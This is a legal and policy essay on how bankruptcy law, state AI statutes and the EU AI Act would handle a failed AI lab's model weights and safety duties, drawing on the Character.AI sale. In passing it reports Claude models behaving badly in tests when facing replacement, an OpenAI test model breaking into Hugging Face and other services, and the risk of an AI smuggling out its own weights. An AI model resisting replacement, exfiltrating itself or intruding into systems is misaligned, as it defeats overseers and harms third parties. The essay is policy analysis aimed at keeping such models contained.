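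The buyer also chooses which of the seller's debts and duties to take on, and the rest stay with a company that will soon be an empty shell. In a purchase-and-assumption, by contrast, the main purpose of the sale is to have the buyer take over the deposits. Under bankruptcy law, a seller and buyer could agree that the buyer will take on the duties attached to a model, but section 363 doesn't require it.

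Bankruptcy sales and failed-bank sales differ less in speed than one might expect. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and sold its main North American business to Barclays within a week. A judge who believed that a lab was about to lose control of its weights could probably approve a sale as quickly. Finding and vetting a suitable buyer in that time would be harder. If no other buyer came forward, a lender could end up with the weights, because section 363(k) generally lets a creditor with a claim on an asset bid the debt it is owed instead of cash.

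A bankruptcy sale does not always free the buyer from earlier claims. General Motors sold its business to a new company in 2009 on terms meant to leave such claims behind. In 2016 an appeals court let some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches pursue the new company, because the old one had not told them about the defect before the sale, as it should have. If a lab concealed what it knew about a model's dangers, its buyer might likewise face earlier claims. The buyer would also be liable for its own conduct after the sale. Both rules mostly help people get compensation after the harm has happened, which is of limited use if the harm is an epidemic.

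Under section 365, if both sides of a contract still have duties to perform, the estate can keep the contract, transfer it to the buyer or reject it. To transfer a contract, the estate has to make good any missed payments and show that the buyer can perform. Rejection counts as a breach and, like the FDIC's power to repudiate contracts, could let a lab's estate drop a contract for outside safety testing. The evaluator's claim for damages would be worth almost nothing, because the breach would harm the public rather than the evaluator.

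Some contracts are harder to transfer. The owner of a patent or copyright can generally block the transfer of a non-exclusive licence, so software or data that the lab licensed from others might not transfer with the weights. Under Section 365(n), companies that license technology from the lab can usually keep using it even if the estate rejects the licence, provided they keep paying. If one of them already holds a copy of the weights, selling the lab won't necessarily recover it.

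### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to fictional characters. It had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). It faced investigations and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children towards self-harm and suicide.

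These cases deterred buyers long before the bankruptcy. In August 2025 the company hired an investment bank, which approached about 28 possible buyers or investors and got only one proposal, which the company couldn't use. The bank's contacts liked the product but thought the legal risk was too great, according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). A lab whose model had caused a disaster would probably have the same trouble finding a buyer outside bankruptcy. A large part of Chapter 11's value to such a company is that it can sell free of earlier claims.

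Character.AI had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, reports that 66 of the 86 employees it had at the end of September had accepted jobs at Disney. Of the 18 left on the payroll, six worked on safety, and the company expected only eight people to stay until the end of the case. The automatic stay protects a company's property but can't keep its employees from leaving. A frontier lab could lose the people who maintain its classifiers in the same way, before a judge had heard the case.

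Disney was also the first opening bidder. It offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims, and had paid $7.5 million of this before the filing. Because the licence was non-exclusive, Character.AI could still sell the rest of its business, including the technology licensed to Disney. Creditors benefit from this arrangement because they receive money from both deals. If the asset were a dangerous model, the same arrangement would give the weights to two companies instead of one, and a manager with a duty to creditors would have good reason to propose it.

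Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions on October 14 for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. They also objected to the auction rules, but Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on October 30 that he would overrule their objections, and the rules took effect on November 4. The next day the company filed a standard contract for bidders that offered the assets "as is" and included none of the nine conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

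On November 14, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a Delaware company formed the day before, as the opening bidder for everything outside Disney's deal. The bidder would pay $10 million in cash and assume some liabilities. The assets included the app, the brand, users' chats, nine patents, and all of Character.AI's models and weights, according to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026). Smirks and Pangs would get $350,000 if the assets went to another bidder.

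Character.AI asked the court to keep secret the name of the financial backer behind the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy and harm its ability to compete in AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. It is reassuring that a judge can require this, but the public learned who was paying only after Smirks and Pangs had signed a contract for a set of AI models. The FDIC's bidders, by contrast, need their regulators' approval before they can see a failed bank's records.

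The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia jointly objected to the sale on November 20. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats by minors. They also argued that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" that state consumer protection and chatbot laws require (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). If a court accepted this argument, a model's buyer would inherit some safety duties even if it hadn't agreed to them.

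At the auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the AI models, with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney got its licence for $20 million, and Immersive Holdings will get the platform if Smirks and Pangs doesn't complete the purchase. Judge Shannon has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete them around December 31, 80 days after the filing. The auction raised the opening bidder's cash offer by almost 150%, so it worked well for creditors.

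### What happened to the duties

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 is the best evidence of what happens to a lab's duties in a bankruptcy sale if nobody intervenes. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 60-page contract, in which Character.AI made the buyer several promises about its past conduct, including how it had obtained users' consent, checked their ages and dealt with state attorneys general. These promises will lapse when the sale closes, and they would be worth little afterwards anyway because the company expects to shut down.

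Smirks and Pangs, the buyer, promised nothing about privacy or safety after the sale. It made the purchase conditional on a court order that let users' data move without anyone's further consent, found the buyer not liable for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale, and imposed no obligation the buyer hadn't accepted. A judge who wanted to add safety duties could have refused to sign such an order, but the buyer could then have walked away, which was a serious threat to a company that had spent a year looking for buyers.

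The buyer agreed to take over the 55 contracts on a list filed on November 14. But some of Character.AI's most important safeguards were company policies, not contracts. In 2025, for example, it had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. North Carolina's attorney general warned that a buyer could reverse limits like this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Similarly, a frontier lab can publish a safety policy with detailed rules on who may use its strongest model, but buying the weights doesn't by itself bind the buyer to those rules.

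The terms improved for users between the November contract and the December announcement. The company now says it won't transfer the accounts of users under 18, or the associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. It doesn't explain the change, but pressure from 42 attorneys general is the obvious explanation. It also says the buyer is committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but doesn't describe any contract term that would require this.

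The models are still part of the sale, although the states had asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and the models trained on them (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). Jones points out that deleting a child's chats doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned from them. As precedents, the states cited orders in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made companies destroy models. In 2022, for example, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models built with data collected from young children through Kurbo's programme. US law can therefore treat a model as something to destroy, not only as something to sell. But the FTC's reason was that the companies had obtained the data improperly, and a model trained on lawful data could still be able to write cyberweapons.

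Character.AI is an imperfect stand-in for a frontier lab in other ways too. It had largely given up building its own models by 2025. Its chief executive at the time told Wired that it relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, Futurism reported. Anyone can download the original versions of those models, so a thief who stole Character.AI's weights would have gained much less than one who stole Mythos 5. The dispute was about private chats and children's safety, and the people at risk were registered users in known states, whose attorneys general had an obvious reason to appear in court. It is less clear who would object in court if the danger were a future cyberattack with no known targets, although national security officials would probably take an interest in a large enough lab.

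### Would the privacy ombudsman help?

Bankruptcy law already has a way to bring an independent expert into a sale. If a company promised customers not to sell their personal information and then wants to sell it, section 363(b)(1) requires the court to have a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed before approving the sale. Congress added this rule in 2005, after the failed online retailer Toysmart tried to sell its customer list despite promising never to. The ombudsman can tell the court how a sale would affect customers' privacy and suggest alternatives, but the judge decides whether to approve it.

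In the Character.AI case, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after requests from the states and from the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog. Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, was appointed on November 18. Her remit is unusually relevant to AI because it covers any proposed sale of "AI-related assets and platform operations", according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). But her task is to advise on consumer privacy. She could object that a model has memorised users' messages, but she would have no particular reason to ask whether the buyer could protect the weights from hackers, and a privacy expert might not be the right person to judge the answer.

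The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe is a more encouraging example of what an ombudsman and state objections can achieve together. The company filed in Missouri in March 2025, holding genetic data on millions of customers. Arizona and other states opposed the sale of this data in *The States’ Objection to the Debtors’ Proposed Sale of Customers’ Assets* (2025), and an ombudsman examined the proposed sale. The winning bidder, a nonprofit called TTAM Research Institute led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, paid $305 million and agreed to honour the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data and set up a privacy advisory board. The judge approved the sale in June 2025, although a few states, including California, still objected.

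So a bankruptcy sale can transfer duties along with a sensitive asset. This worked for 23andMe partly because a well-funded bidder was willing to accept those duties, and partly because the law required the court to consider the company's published privacy promises. A published promise to guard a model's weights has no such legal effect on a sale.

Section 333 of the Code, which covers hospitals and other health care businesses, is a better template for AI safety. When one of these businesses files for bankruptcy, the court generally has to order the appointment of a patient care ombudsman within 30 days. The ombudsman monitors the quality of care, reports to the court at least every 60 days and must alert it if care is getting significantly worse. An equivalent for AI labs would check on the security staff, the access logs and the classifiers from the start of the case, when the risk is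 greatest. A privacy ombudsman, by contrast, may arrive only a few weeks before the sale. Sixty days between reports would be far too long for a lab, but Congress could shorten the interval. Until it passes such a law, a judge could perhaps appoint an examiner under section 1104 to examine how a lab guards its models, though this would stretch the role, since examiners usually investigate fraud and mismanagement.

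### State law and the police power

Filing for bankruptcy doesn't exempt a company from regulation. Another federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), requires the managers of a bankrupt company to operate its property according to the valid laws of the state where the property is. If a state required labs to keep their strongest models under guard, a bankrupt lab couldn't dismiss the guards to save money for its creditors. However, some courts apply the statute only while a company is operating, not once it is just liquidating. The statute also adds no requirements to state law, so the managers can drop any safeguard that no other statute requires. Once the sale closes, the buyer has to obey only the laws that apply to it as the new owner.

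Regulators can also enforce the law without the bankruptcy court's permission. Section 362(b)(4) exempts them from the automatic stay when they use their police and regulatory power, which covers areas such as health, safety and consumer protection. They can sue the company and enforce an order that requires it to do something or stop doing it. They can't use this exemption to collect a fine, because the government would then be paid ahead of other creditors. Courts often ask whether the agency is trying to protect the public or to get paid.

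This exception would probably apply to a dangerous model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its regulatory power, on national security grounds, to order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A bankruptcy filing by Anthropic probably wouldn't have ended that order. In 1998 Congress extended the exception to the international organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a bankrupt chemical company can't use the stay to keep weapons inspectors out.

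The exception is less useful when an agency wants to secure a model rather than restrict it, because it removes an obstacle to regulators but gives them no new powers. An agency that can ban exports of a model may be able to block its sale to a foreign buyer, but it would need some other authority to take custody of the weights or choose who gets them. The agency would also need to know about the problem. A company has to tell its creditors and contract partners about a sale, and in the Character.AI case anyone could read most of the documents online. A lab might have good security reasons for asking to seal every filing about its weights, but sealing them would make it harder for outsiders to object.

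### Could a lab simply abandon a dangerous model?

If nobody wants to buy the model, section 554 lets the estate abandon property that is burdensome or of little value to it. Abandonment is usually harmless. Character.AI, for example, asked to give up its New York office and abandon whatever furniture and supplies remained there. But abandoned weights would go back to a company with no money and perhaps no staff. The copies would stay on a cloud provider's disks until somebody deleted them, and nobody would have both the duty and the budget to guard them.

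The Supreme Court limited a trustee's power to abandon property in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a bankrupt company that processed waste oil, had more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers at a site in New York. Cleaning up the site would have cost more than the site was worth, so the bankruptcy trustee abandoned it. The 24-hour guards left and the fire-suppression system was shut down. New York then had to clean up most of the site itself, at a cost of about $2.5 million. The Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a state law that is reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

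The facts closely resemble what might happen to a lab. The estate had something dangerous that nobody would buy, and the trustee removed its guards to save money. The majority cited the loss of security as one reason the abandonment had made things worse. A state that wanted to stop a lab's trustee from abandoning its model weights would cite the case.

The state might not win, however. The Court called its exception narrow and limited it to laws reasonably calculated to protect the public from "imminent and identifiable harm". Many lower courts have therefore blocked abandonment only when the danger was immediate. Leaking oil is easy to identify and test, but a model on an unguarded server harms nobody until someone copies it, and experts may disagree about how much damage it could do after that. The state would have an easier case if the lab's own tests had found that the model could help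 to build biological weapons, or if intruders had already tried to steal it.

Even a win wouldn't guarantee that anyone guarded the weights. Courts often put the cost of dealing with hazardous property ahead of ordinary creditors, but an estate with no money can't pay it. Unlike cleaning up contaminated oil, deleting weights costs almost nothing. A trustee with a worthless and dangerous model could ask the court for permission to delete every copy in the estate's control, and creditors would have little reason to object. If the model were valuable, they would object, and *Midlantic* wouldn't prevent a sale because it restricts only abandonment. The case also applies only if the trustee would be breaking a law, so a state could use it to keep a bankrupt lab's guards in place only if it had already made it illegal to leave a dangerous model unguarded.

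## Which safety obligations could a new holder be made to assume?

A new holder's safety obligations would probably be harder to enforce in court than a bank's obligation to repay the deposits it takes over from a failed rival. A customer who was refused a deposit could sue the bank for the exact amount. But if the buyer of a dangerous model dismissed half of the people who watch for misuse, it would be hard to say who had lost what, and possibly nobody would have the right to sue.

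The terms of a deposit can also change. A bank that takes over a failed bank's deposits can usually lower the interest rate, but customers can then withdraw their money without penalty. People whom a model could harm have no similar way to opt out if a new holder weakens the safeguards. The duty to guard a model also has no natural end date, whereas a deposit ends when the bank pays it back.

A lab's safety obligations come from statutes, the safety frameworks that labs publish, contracts with outsiders, and daily practices that nobody has written down as duties. A buyer can't negotiate its way out of a statute, but the main American ones apply to whoever trained the model, which usually isn't the buyer.

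### Do the statutes bind a buyer?

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from theft.

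A company that buys a finished model has not trained it. Further training could make the company a frontier developer, but apparently only if the company itself used more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. New York has since adopted nearly the same definition, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that companies that only use, license or host other people's models fall outside it.

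Suppose a large lab buys a failed rival's model through a new subsidiary. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a frontier developer is large, but not affiliates' training when deciding whether a company is a frontier developer at all. The subsidiary hasn't trained any models, so it seems to have no obligations under the law, however rich its parent is. It would be better if the lab bought the model in its own name. The lab's own models already make it a large frontier developer, and its framework has to cover "its" frontier models, which would probably include one it had bought.

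A company that only stored the weights would also escape these obligations. This is odd, because the California Legislature evidently knew that storage can be dangerous. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model, but only storage by a frontier developer.

The failed lab stays under the law for a while. A lab that earned $3 billion in 2026 and stopped all sales in January 2027 would remain a large frontier developer until the end of 2027, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. If its trustee dismissed the guards in breach of the lab's framework, the trustee would be breaking state law, and the state could cite *Midlantic* to stop the trustee from abandoning the weights. The duty to follow the framework would lapse on January 1, 2028, even if the lab still had the weights.

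Staff protections don't transfer with the model either. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, and it lets them sue. They seem to be the only private parties who can sue under the law, since only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A safety engineer who moved to the shell company would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

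New York lawmakers originally had a better rule for binding buyers. Under an early text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, *A. 6453* on the New York State Senate's website, anyone who received all of a developer's rights in a frontier model would count as the large developer and take on the Act's duties. The clause was still in the bill when lawmakers passed it on June 12, 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2025).

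That clause would have covered the shell company, because it applied regardless of how much the recipient earned or who had trained the model. The bill as introduced would also have required courts to disregard corporate structures set up to avoid liability. However, the clause would not have applied if the lab kept any right for itself, or if a custodian held the weights without owning them.

The amended Act omits the transfer clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that her opening proposal was almost word for word California's SB 53. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the earlier article and adopted California's definition. The transfer clause may have been dropped because California had nothing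 like it, not because anybody objected to it.

The remaining obligation is in section 1428, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). It requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services and renew it "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which would be useful when a buyer is as obscure as Smirks and Pangs was. But it is unclear whether the seller or the buyer has to renew, and a buyer that has trained nothing probably doesn't have to file at all. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company that had paid billions for a model could treat as a minor expense.

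New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The department is a promising regulator for custody transfers because it also supervises banks and closed Signature Bank in 2023. It can write rules under the Act, so it could perhaps require large developers to file a plan for transferring their models before the developers get into trouble. Its rules probably couldn't cover buyers whom the statute leaves out. The Act also wouldn't cover a government body that took custody, since New York's definition of a "person" includes only nongovernmental organisations and individuals.

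Both states' definitions of an incident are also poorly suited to custody. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a dangerous model but hadn't yet hurt anyone, even the original developer might not have to report it. The version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have required a report within 72 hours of a theft that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

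The EU AI Act comes closer to binding a buyer. Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body, including a public authority, that develops a general-purpose model or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Article 55 directly requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on. The definition has no revenue test, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a shell company with no revenue could still be fined up to €15 million.

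A buyer is less certain to count as a provider. The buyer didn't develop the model or commission it, and the Act defines placing on the market as making a model available in the EU for the first time. A buyer that kept selling the failed lab's model could argue that the lab had already placed it on the market. The European Commission would probably reject this argument, because accepting it could leave a model on the market with no responsible provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so fine-tuning alone would rarely make the buyer a provider. A holder that kept the weights in storage and offered nothing in the EU would have no duties as a provider.

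| New holder | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab buying in its own name | Probably covered | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered if it sells access in the EU |
| Shell company that runs the model | Not covered | Covered if it gets all the rights | Not covered | Probably covered if it sells access in the EU |
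| Company that only stores the weights | Not covered | Covered if it gets all the rights | Not covered | Not covered |

Even the state duties that apply may not last. DWT warns that both state laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. If a court struck down SB 53, a clause in the transfer contract requiring the buyer to "comply with SB 53" would no longer impose any duties. Copying the duties into the contract would be safer.

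### What do the published frameworks commit anyone to?

Bringing buyers under the state laws would add limited protection, because those laws let each company's own safety framework determine most of what it must do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

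The standard is demanding for a young industry, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still score only 54%. The scores measure what companies promise in their documents, and a company may do more than it has promised. A transfer depends on the promises, though, because a buyer can't take over a practice that the seller never committed to.

Much of the wording would let a buyer do as it liked. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major steps like pausing development, often without a clear statement of who decides. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so a buyer could drop a safeguard on the grounds that another lab's model was just as dangerous. None of the twelve scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept, so it would be hard to prove that a buyer had accepted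 too much.

These promises also don't pass to a buyer along with the weights. If the buyer is another large lab, the model would come under that lab's framework, which may be much weaker. A buyer could adopt the seller's framework and then rewrite it, since SB 53 requires only that a large developer publish a material change and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues report that some companies have already weakened their frameworks without clear justification. If the buyer bought the whole company instead of its assets, the original developer and its framework would remain, but the new owners could revise the framework in the same way.

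A contract clause requiring the buyer to follow the failed lab's framework would be nearly worthless. The contract would have to list the specific measures in force on a particular date and stop the buyer from changing them on its own.

### Contracts and unwritten practice

Contracts are easier to pass on, because the other party can insist on them. The most important may be the agreement with the cloud host. Hosts aren't frontier developers under the state laws, so this agreement may be all that obliges the host to guard its copy of the weights, delete it on request and hand over the access logs. A new holder should take it over, or sign a replacement, before the sale closes.

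Customer contracts limit how the model can be used, and a buyer that wants the revenue will normally keep the contracts. It may want to relax the limits, however, and customers would rarely object. Federal law generally bars a company from transferring a contract with a federal agency without the government's consent, which agencies give through a three-way agreement called a novation. The government can therefore refuse to let an unsuitable company take over a testing agreement, but refusing doesn't stop the company from buying the weights.

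Evaluators have the weakest position because a lab's estate can drop their contracts cheaply. If a buyer can choose which contracts to take over, as Character.AI's buyer did, those for outside testing will be among the first it declines.

Some safeguards aren't in any document. An engineer may have learned that a certain series of harmless-looking biology questions often precedes an attack. A manager may insist that two people approve every copy of the weights, although no policy requires it. Somebody has to record such practices while these people still work at the lab. Recording the result each practice achieves would be better than recording the exact settings, because a classifier setting that works in March may be useless by June. A duty to block a confirmed universal jailbreak within 48 hours would stay useful longer, and an outsider could check it.

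### When obligations conflict

Safety obligations can contradict each other. This doesn't happen with a failed bank's deposits, because even if there is too little money for everyone, paying one depositor never breaches a duty to another. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. If regulators decided after a collapse that one of those models was too dangerous to keep, the new holder would face both a promise to preserve the weights and a demand to delete them.

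Anthropic gave reasons for the promise. Some users value particular models, researchers want to compare old models with new ones, and some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also thinks models might have morally relevant interests. None of the potential beneficiaries could enforce the promise in court.

The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", which wouldn't end just because Anthropic filed for bankruptcy or sold its assets. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, even a dissolved company generally continues for three years to wind up its affairs. Read literally, the promise could therefore still apply to a shell company that no longer had the weights, but not to the buyer that did. Anthropic repeated the pledge in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of how its models should behave, with an exception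 for extreme cases such as a legal requirement. It also said there that it will try to keep the weights even after the company is gone. A promise to try is a weak basis for binding a buyer, but it does suggest what Anthropic would want a transfer contract to include.

Most old models pose no safety problem for a new holder to resolve. Claude Opus 3, for example, is far behind current models, so keeping it endangers nobody. Anthropic retired it in January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) explains that it was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process.

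Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* describes the hard case, in which a lab discovers that a model already in use is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights may then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should break its promise to preserve the weights in that situation, and that it shouldn't have made the promise at all. *Model weight preservation* finds the worry fairly compelling and argues that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. A collapse strengthens Haggstrom's case, since the lab that made the promise can no longer pay to guard the weights.

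Still, deletion is irreversible, and researchers might learn something from a dangerous model that would help with the next one. A commenter on Haggstrom's essay suggests keeping the weights in a high-security facility with no network connection, letting safety researchers study them there, and setting a date for permanent deletion. This compromise would be a good default for a model that no buyer is fit to run.

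Other conflicts are likely. People suing the lab may want the weights as evidence while a regulator wants them destroyed. Keeping 30 days of traffic helps staff catch attackers, but users may have a right to have their data deleted. Security teams that rely on a restricted model to find flaws in their software will want to keep access in the weeks when switching it off would be safest. A transfer contract would need to rank the obligations, much as banking law ranks a failed bank's creditors. Court orders and statutes have to come first. The security of the weights should come next, ahead of preservation and service to customers.

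### A schedule of assumed obligations

The draft contract that bidders receive at the start should include the safety duties, since adding them is much harder once a buyer has signed. The contract should also give a public agency (the "supervisor") the right to enforce these duties, because a safety obligation otherwise has no creditor to enforce it. American contract law lets two parties give a third party this right.

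The schedule would begin by listing every set of weights, including intermediate and fine-tuned versions, with its cryptographic hash and the location of each known copy. It should also cover any model that the buyer trains to imitate the original. Otherwise, the buyer could transfer the dangerous abilities to a new set of weights that the obligations don't cover. The required safeguards should start at the level in place 90 days before the lab filed for bankruptcy, because a lab that is running out of money may cut security first.

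Security would be the strictest duty. The holder would have to keep the weights only in approved places, limit access to people on a list, and make every cloud host sign the same terms. The supervisor could enforce this without first proving that anyone had suffered harm. A serious breach, such as an unapproved copy, would let the supervisor immediately stop all use of the model and move the weights to a standby custodian. Because money damages are a poor remedy for a leak, the contract should say that the supervisor may seek an immediate court order.

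The holder would also have to keep the existing limits on who may use the model and for what. It could not publish the weights, weaken a classifier or open a restricted version to new customers without the supervisor's written approval. If it did, it would lose the right to offer the model to outside customers until an evaluator confirmed that the limits were back in place. The daily loss of revenue would probably deter the holder more than a $1 million fine.

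The schedule should set numerical requirements for monitoring. It might require the holder to keep traffic for 30 days, employ a minimum number of people who can retune the classifiers, and block a confirmed universal jailbreak within 48 hours. Some failures will happen despite good-faith effort, so the holder could have a week to fix a staffing shortage before the supervisor hired someone else to do the work at the holder's expense. The contract could also set a payment for each missed deadline, but courts refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment instead of a fair estimate of the loss.

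Outside evaluators should be able to test the model before the new holder first runs it and again after any significant further training. The holder could not put the new version into use until they had tested it. The contract should let an evaluator who lost access ask a court to restore it.

The reporting duty should be broader than those in state law. The holder would have to tell the supervisor within 24 hours of suspecting that someone had taken the weights, even if no one had been hurt. Concealing a theft should be grounds for ending the holder's custody. Staff who reported a danger would get the protection that SB 53 gives a frontier developer's employees, and could sue under the contract. The holder would also agree to follow the duties of a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue and whoever trained the model. The supervisor could then enforce those duties under the contract,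 though the contract can't extend the California Attorney General's statutory powers.

The holder would have to keep one disconnected copy of each model for a fixed period, then delete it unless the supervisor extended the period. The holder could delete a copy earlier only under a legal order, or if the supervisor and an independent evaluator jointly found that nobody could keep it safe. Anyone with a recognised interest, such as a party to a lawsuit who needed the weights as evidence, would get notice and a chance to object. Deletion can't be undone, so two organisations should have to approve each one.

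These duties also need an end, because a bidder could estimate the cost of guarding a model for a limited time much more easily than the cost of guarding it forever. A sensible rule would release the holder once an evaluator found that freely downloadable models had all of this model's dangerous capabilities. That might take only a year or two.

The holder could not sell, license or pledge the weights without the supervisor's consent, and any later holder would have to sign the same schedule. The most difficult problem is that the schedule could fail if the new holder itself went bankrupt, which is the situation it was written to cover. The holder's estate could reject the contract under section 365, and bankruptcy law generally doesn't enforce a clause that cancels a contract because one party has become insolvent.

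One way to avoid this is for a public body or trust to keep ownership of the weights and license the new holder to run the model under the conditions in the schedule. If the holder failed, its estate would have only the licence, and rejecting the licence would mean giving up the right to use the model. But bidders would pay less for a licence than for the model itself, and the failed lab's creditors would want somebody to make up the difference.

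## Who could take the model, and who would pay for its safekeeping?

If a trust owned the weights, somebody would still have to guard them, and perhaps run them for customers. Few organisations could do both well, and most of those are competitors of the failed lab.

### What a fit holder needs

A holder's security has to be good enough to stop the people who would want the model. For a model that can find flaws in every major operating system, those people would include foreign intelligence services. A bidder's description of its own security is weak evidence, so the public supervisor would do better to hire specialists to break into each bidder's systems and try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights.

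The holder needs computing power only if it runs the model. Serving customers can take thousands of specialised chips, and the classifiers need some as well. A holder that only stores the model needs little more than disks, guards and a building.

The holder also needs staff who can recognise an attack and retune the classifiers. Staff may leave before a sale, as they did at Character.AI, so the supervisor should require each bidder to name the failed lab's security staff who have agreed to join it.

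A fit holder can pay for custody without income from the model, because the supervisor may order it to stop using the model at any time. It also has lawful and visible owners. Bidders for a dangerous model should have to name everyone who controls or finances them before they see anything confidential.

### The candidates

Rival labs have the best staff for the job and plenty of chips, but their mixed record of controlling their own models suggests they could lose track of a transferred one too. In the summer of 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing with few safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and several other services. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

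The big cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, already protect other people's confidential data. They may also have the weights on their machines, so leaving them there would avoid making another copy. But all three develop their own AI models, so they aren't neutral. The failed lab could also owe them a lot of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic failed, the suppliers under those contracts would probably be its largest creditors, and creditors care more about getting a high price for the model than about finding a careful buyer.

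Liability might also deter cloud companies. Porcaro wants courts to treat advanced AI like dynamite blasting, so that a hosting company and a model's user would both be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. This would encourage good security, but it could also make a cloud company refuse custody or charge far more for it. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied this rule only to activities that threaten physical harm.

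Among government bodies, the US Energy Department's national laboratories are the most plausible custodians. They already protect nuclear weapons secrets, run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and don't need to make a profit. But they have less experience than AI companies in screening millions of customer requests, and would struggle to match those companies' salaries. The bigger worry is that the government would want to use the model. The FDIC has no use for a failed bank's loans except to collect or sell them, but an intelligence agency could find many uses for a model that breaks into computers. A law that gave custody to a national laboratory would have to deny such agencies access to the model and let a court or an inspector general read the access logs.

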